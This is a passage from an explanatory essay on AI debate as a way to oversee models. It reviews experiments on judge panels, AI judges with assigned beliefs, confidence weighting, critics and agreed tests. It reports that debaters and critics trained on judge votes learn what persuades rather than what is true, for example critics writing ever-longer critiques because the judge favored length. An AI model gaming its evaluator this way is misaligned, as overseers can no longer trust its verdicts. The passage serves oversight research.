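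The early debates by Barnes and colleagues tested something close to this. They used short physics problems that need little calculation but a careful grasp of concepts. One expert defended the right answer and another defended a worse one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. That is very little time to learn a concept, since even a whole course often leaves physics students with their old ideas. A debate judge's task is easier in that they only have to choose between two answers, but one of the experts is trying to make them choose the worse one.

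## Changing the panel, the judge or the question

If the remedy judge can't learn to value trials from a short debate, the people running it can use a panel of several people, hand the decision to an AI model, or change what the judge has to decide. Researchers have tested panels and AI judges in debates, but most of the evidence on changing the question comes from other fields.

### Panels that vote and panels that talk

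A panel can correct only the mistakes that its members don't share, so the nine judges with the same false belief in the previous section were no help. When people err in different ways, pooling their answers can work very well. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

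Talking lets a group discard a wild guess, and separate groups cannot copy one another's mistakes. But Navajas and colleagues limit their finding to general knowledge questions, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is correct, and to people with no reason to vote strategically. A panel deciding about the remedy might not agree on how to recognize a good answer.

Carro and colleagues tested voting on debates. Each of 216 people read a debate and gave a verdict alone. The researchers then sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and either counted the votes equally or gave more weight to confident judges.

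| How the group decided | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, all groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence, all groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Weighted votes, most members began with the true general belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Weighted votes, most members began with the false general belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |

Voting exaggerates the improvement. Majority votes gained almost 20 points in accuracy, while the 216 individuals gained 13. A majority vote lowers accuracy when members are usually wrong and raises it when they are usually right. If three people make independent mistakes, their majority is right 43 percent of the time when each person is right 45 percent of the time, and 62 percent of the time when each is right 58 percent of the time. So most of the apparent benefit of voting comes from individual accuracy rising from below 50 percent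 to above it.

Final accuracy is a fairer measure. Voting weighted by confidence gave the correct answer in 47 of 72 groups (65.3 percent), compared with 45 groups without the weighting. Everyone who read a debate and decided alone was right 58.6 percent of the time on average, and with only 72 groups, the difference between 65.3 and 58.6 percent could be due to chance. Groups in which most members began with the false general belief were still wrong more often than right.

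Confidence weighting also has a weakness with a judge like ours. If votes count in proportion to confidence, a remedy judge who is 90 percent confident outvotes two colleagues who are 40 and 45 percent confident.

Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people discussed the claim in small groups for three to ten minutes. Of these, 80 had the right answer before the discussion and 79 had it afterward, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

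This is compatible with the Eiffel Tower result. People who have all read the same debate have few new arguments to offer one another, and Carro and colleagues, unlike Navajas and colleagues, did not pool the answers of separate groups. A panel might gain more if its members read different debates on the same question, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Why diversity matters more than size

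The value of an extra judge depends on how strongly judges' errors are correlated. If *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors, averaging the opinions of *n* judges is about as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.3 between judges, seven judges are worth 2.5 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 3.3. If recruiting people with more varied backgrounds lowers the correlation to 0.1, seven judges are worth 4.4.

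Experiments with AI judges fit this. When Carro and colleagues enlarged panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven, accuracy did not reliably improve. Discussion lowered the accuracy of the seven-copy panels from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, but raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges whose general belief was true gave up the correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges whose general belief was false adopted the correct answer 8.6 percent of the time. In the varied panels, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. The varied panels mixed both models and personas, so we can't tell which kind of variety helped.

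Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) formed three-member juries from the best of 16 small models, which marked answers using an answer key. Voting raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, from about 89 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent, voting would have raised it to about 97 percent, so their errors must have overlapped almost completely.

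A useful panel on the remedy needs both people who trust trials and people who don't, and the organizers have to know that this is the belief that matters. Random recruitment doesn't guarantee such a panel. If 70 percent of the population distrusts trials, about 90 percent of random nine-person panels will have a majority that distrusts them.

A split vote may then be more useful than the majority verdict. If the judges who trust trials vote one way and the rest vote the other, the organizers learn that the dispute is about standards of evidence and can keep that verdict out of the training data.

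### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Developers could also ignore verdicts that judges are unsure of. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the remaining verdicts were more accurate. This works only if judges are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* scored judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On COVID-19 claims, debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges did worse before the debate than if they had always said 50 percent, and slightly better afterward. They were still overconfident after the debate, especially when they gave probabilities above 80 percent.

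A false belief can reverse the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Carro and colleagues assigned true or false beliefs to AI judges and calculated how often a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one. A figure of 50 percent would mean that confidence did not help to tell them apart. The figure was 83 to 89 percent for judges with true beliefs and 10 to 37 percent for judges with false ones. These judges were less confident in their correct answers because those answers contradicted their assigned beliefs. A confidence cutoff would therefore discard most of the verdicts in which debate had led them to the correct answer.

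UK AISI lists as an open question whether to discount individual answers that raters are unsure of, or all answers from raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Discounting raters seems more promising here, because a test on treatments with known effects could show that the remedy judge is often confident and wrong about medicine. That works only if the people setting the test have the right answers.

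### AI models as judges

An AI judge is cheap to run and doesn't tire, and developers can choose one that already gives trials appropriate weight, which would solve the problem for this remedy. But someone still has to decide which standards the model should apply, and that person may make the same mistake as the remedy judge.

Researchers have also used AI judges to imitate people with particular beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, politics and other characteristics, along with their answers to questions such as whether masks protect against COVID-19. With debate, these persona judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters also knew the persona, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona.

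A model given people's beliefs, half of them skeptical, was oddly more accurate than those people, but it seems to have imitated them poorly. After a debate, persona judges agreed with the matching human on 66.1 percent of claims, while two unrelated judges with the same levels of accuracy would agree on about 61 percent by chance. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans slightly more often than the persona judges did.

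Carro and colleagues gave models false general beliefs and had them judge the technology debates. The table compares those judges with the same models without an assigned belief.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before and after debate | False belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
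| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further into the false belief, although the change for Claude was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved but were still wrong on most claims. People who began with the false general belief and judged alone did much better, rising from 20 to 44 percent.

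These results are weak evidence about how a judge gives up a belief, because telling a model to adopt a belief is a poor substitute for testing a judge who already holds it. The models could mostly give the right answers, as the middle column shows, but answered wrongly because the prompt told them to. The prompt also told them to respond "authentically" from the assigned belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a change of verdict may reflect how a model balances two instructions. And the prompt stated the belief in a single sentence, without any experiences that had led to it. The remedy judge has a sore back, two friends and a pain diary, any of which a debater could use.

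Carro and colleagues also tried to instill beliefs in three small models by adjusting their internal activity to resemble that of a character likely to hold those beliefs, such as someone afraid of flying. On its own, this method barely instilled the false beliefs in two of the models, and it damaged the third's knowledge of the correct answers. A model that acquired a false belief during training, along with reasons for it, might be a better substitute.

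### When a critic helps

A weaker AI judge may fail because it cannot find a flaw in an answer that a critic can point out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

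In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further replies added almost nothing. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that the successful critics, unlike the failed ones, were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and had judges who checked what they said. In one of the failed pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 82 percent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed when it had no critic. With a critic, that fell to 31 percent, as the judge began to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

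Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both kinds of task have answers that a computer can check. The second condition is still useful for thinking about the remedy judge. When the critic cites a trial, this judge can verify the quotation but has no method they would accept for checking whether trials are trustworthy. An instruction to check every claim would make them more careful but would not give them such a method.

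Training raises another problem, because the solver and the critic both learn what persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that without a critic, the judge's votes became a less and less reliable guide to the true answers during training, but with a critic they stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it for the true answers.

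In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict on solutions to mathematics problems. The critic learned slowly, even though a critic rewarded only for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic or too hard to shift.

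### Arguing from the judge's own premises

The correct debater may do better to argue from the judge's existing standards than to try to change them. Psychologists have studied a version of this called moral reframing, or arguing for a position using the listener's values rather than one's own. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2013 that American conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection after reading about contaminated water and the need to keep nature pure. The usual argument, about harm to nature, had less effect. In this experiment, the purity argument largely removed the gap in support between conservatives and liberals.

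In 2015 they found similar effects on other issues. For example, liberals were more willing to support military spending when the argument appealed to fairness. But people rarely argued this way unprompted. When the researchers asked liberals and conservatives to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten in either group appealed to the other's values.

An AI debater could be much better at this than most people, but only if it knows what the judge believes. It is less clear how much that would help on questions of fact. The chatbot that tailored its response to Republicans' values did no better than the one that just addressed their claims about the 2020 election. Among the persona judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, telling both debaters about the judge raised accuracy only from 77.3 to 78.5 percent. Both debaters can use the information, so it favors the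 one defending the correct answer only if the judge's premises support that answer better than the incorrect one.

When reframing works, it changes a person's verdict but not their framework. For example, a conservative who comes to support clean water laws for the sake of purity has no new reason to care about harm to wildlife.

### Settling which sources to trust first

People sometimes adjust their standards to reach the conclusion they prefer. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed this in 2005 by asking people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other well educated, and people tended to decide that whichever strength the man had mattered more. When people committed to their criteria before learning about the applicants, the bias disappeared.

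A debate could follow the same order. The judge would say how much weight to give trials, personal reports and expert opinion before learning the topic, and the debaters would argue about those weights using treatments with known effects. Judges search harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence, and at this stage they wouldn't know which evidence was unwelcome.

A simpler method is to ask judges to imagine the opposite result. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and told some students to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling other students to be as fair as possible.

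Both methods address judges who adjust their standards to favor the conclusion they prefer. They would help less with the remedy judge, who discounts trials whatever the results. Such a judge could commit in advance to distrusting trials and then apply that rule consistently. Committing early would still let the correct debater present the painkiller trials before the judge had a remedy to defend.

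### Agreeing on a test

The debaters and the judge might also agree on a test that satisfies both standards of evidence. For the remedy, they could use an n-of-1 trial, an experiment on a single patient. In each of eight two-week periods, the judge takes the remedy for one week and an identical-looking dummy pill for the other, in a random order that someone else keeps secret. At the end of each period, the judge writes down which week was less painful.

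Before starting, the judge says what they expect. If the remedy works, they think the remedy week will be better 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, they accept that the figure will be 50 percent. Suppose the remedy week turns out better in only four of the eight periods:

likelihood ratio = (0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴) / 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.017

The judge started with odds of 4 to 1 that the remedy works. The odds are now about 0.07 to 1, a probability of 0.06. No number of published trials could have lowered the most distrustful judge's probability below 0.78, but this evidence comes from the judge's own back. It also adds a comparison group to the judge's personal experience, which might change how the judge thinks about other treatments.

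The test takes 16 weeks and concerns one person, so it can't settle many debates. A debater who expects to lose it also has an incentive to object to the terms, but the judge can ask why they object. Refusing to accept any test is some evidence of a weak case.

People need to agree on both the procedure and what each result would mean. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted a £500 bet from John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat. They set up markers at equal heights along a straight canal and looked at them through a telescope. Wallace's side saw the middle marker standing higher than the far one, as it should on a curved surface. Hampden's referee looked at the same view and said it proved the water was flat. The umpire awarded the money to Wallace, and Hampden spent years attacking Wallace in public. If the two men had first drawn what each expected to see, the referee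 would have had less room to reinterpret the result.

#### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof is the extreme case of this idea. Everyone agrees in advance that the claim stands if software such as Lean accepts the proof, so the judge's opinion of the claim no longer matters. A debater who claims that a sorting program always puts a list in order can submit a proof for the software to check, and the judge only has to confirm that the statement proved is the right one.

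The remedy question does not fit this form. A proof could show that the researchers calculated the trial results correctly, or that a useless remedy would rarely produce a particular result if they assigned patients at random. But the software takes its premises as given, so it cannot check whether patients reported their pain honestly, or whether an average across hundreds of people should guide one person's treatment. The remedy judge objects to that last step. Formalizing the argument would make the disputed premise easier to see, but the debaters would still have to argue about it in ordinary language, and no test could settle it if it were a value.
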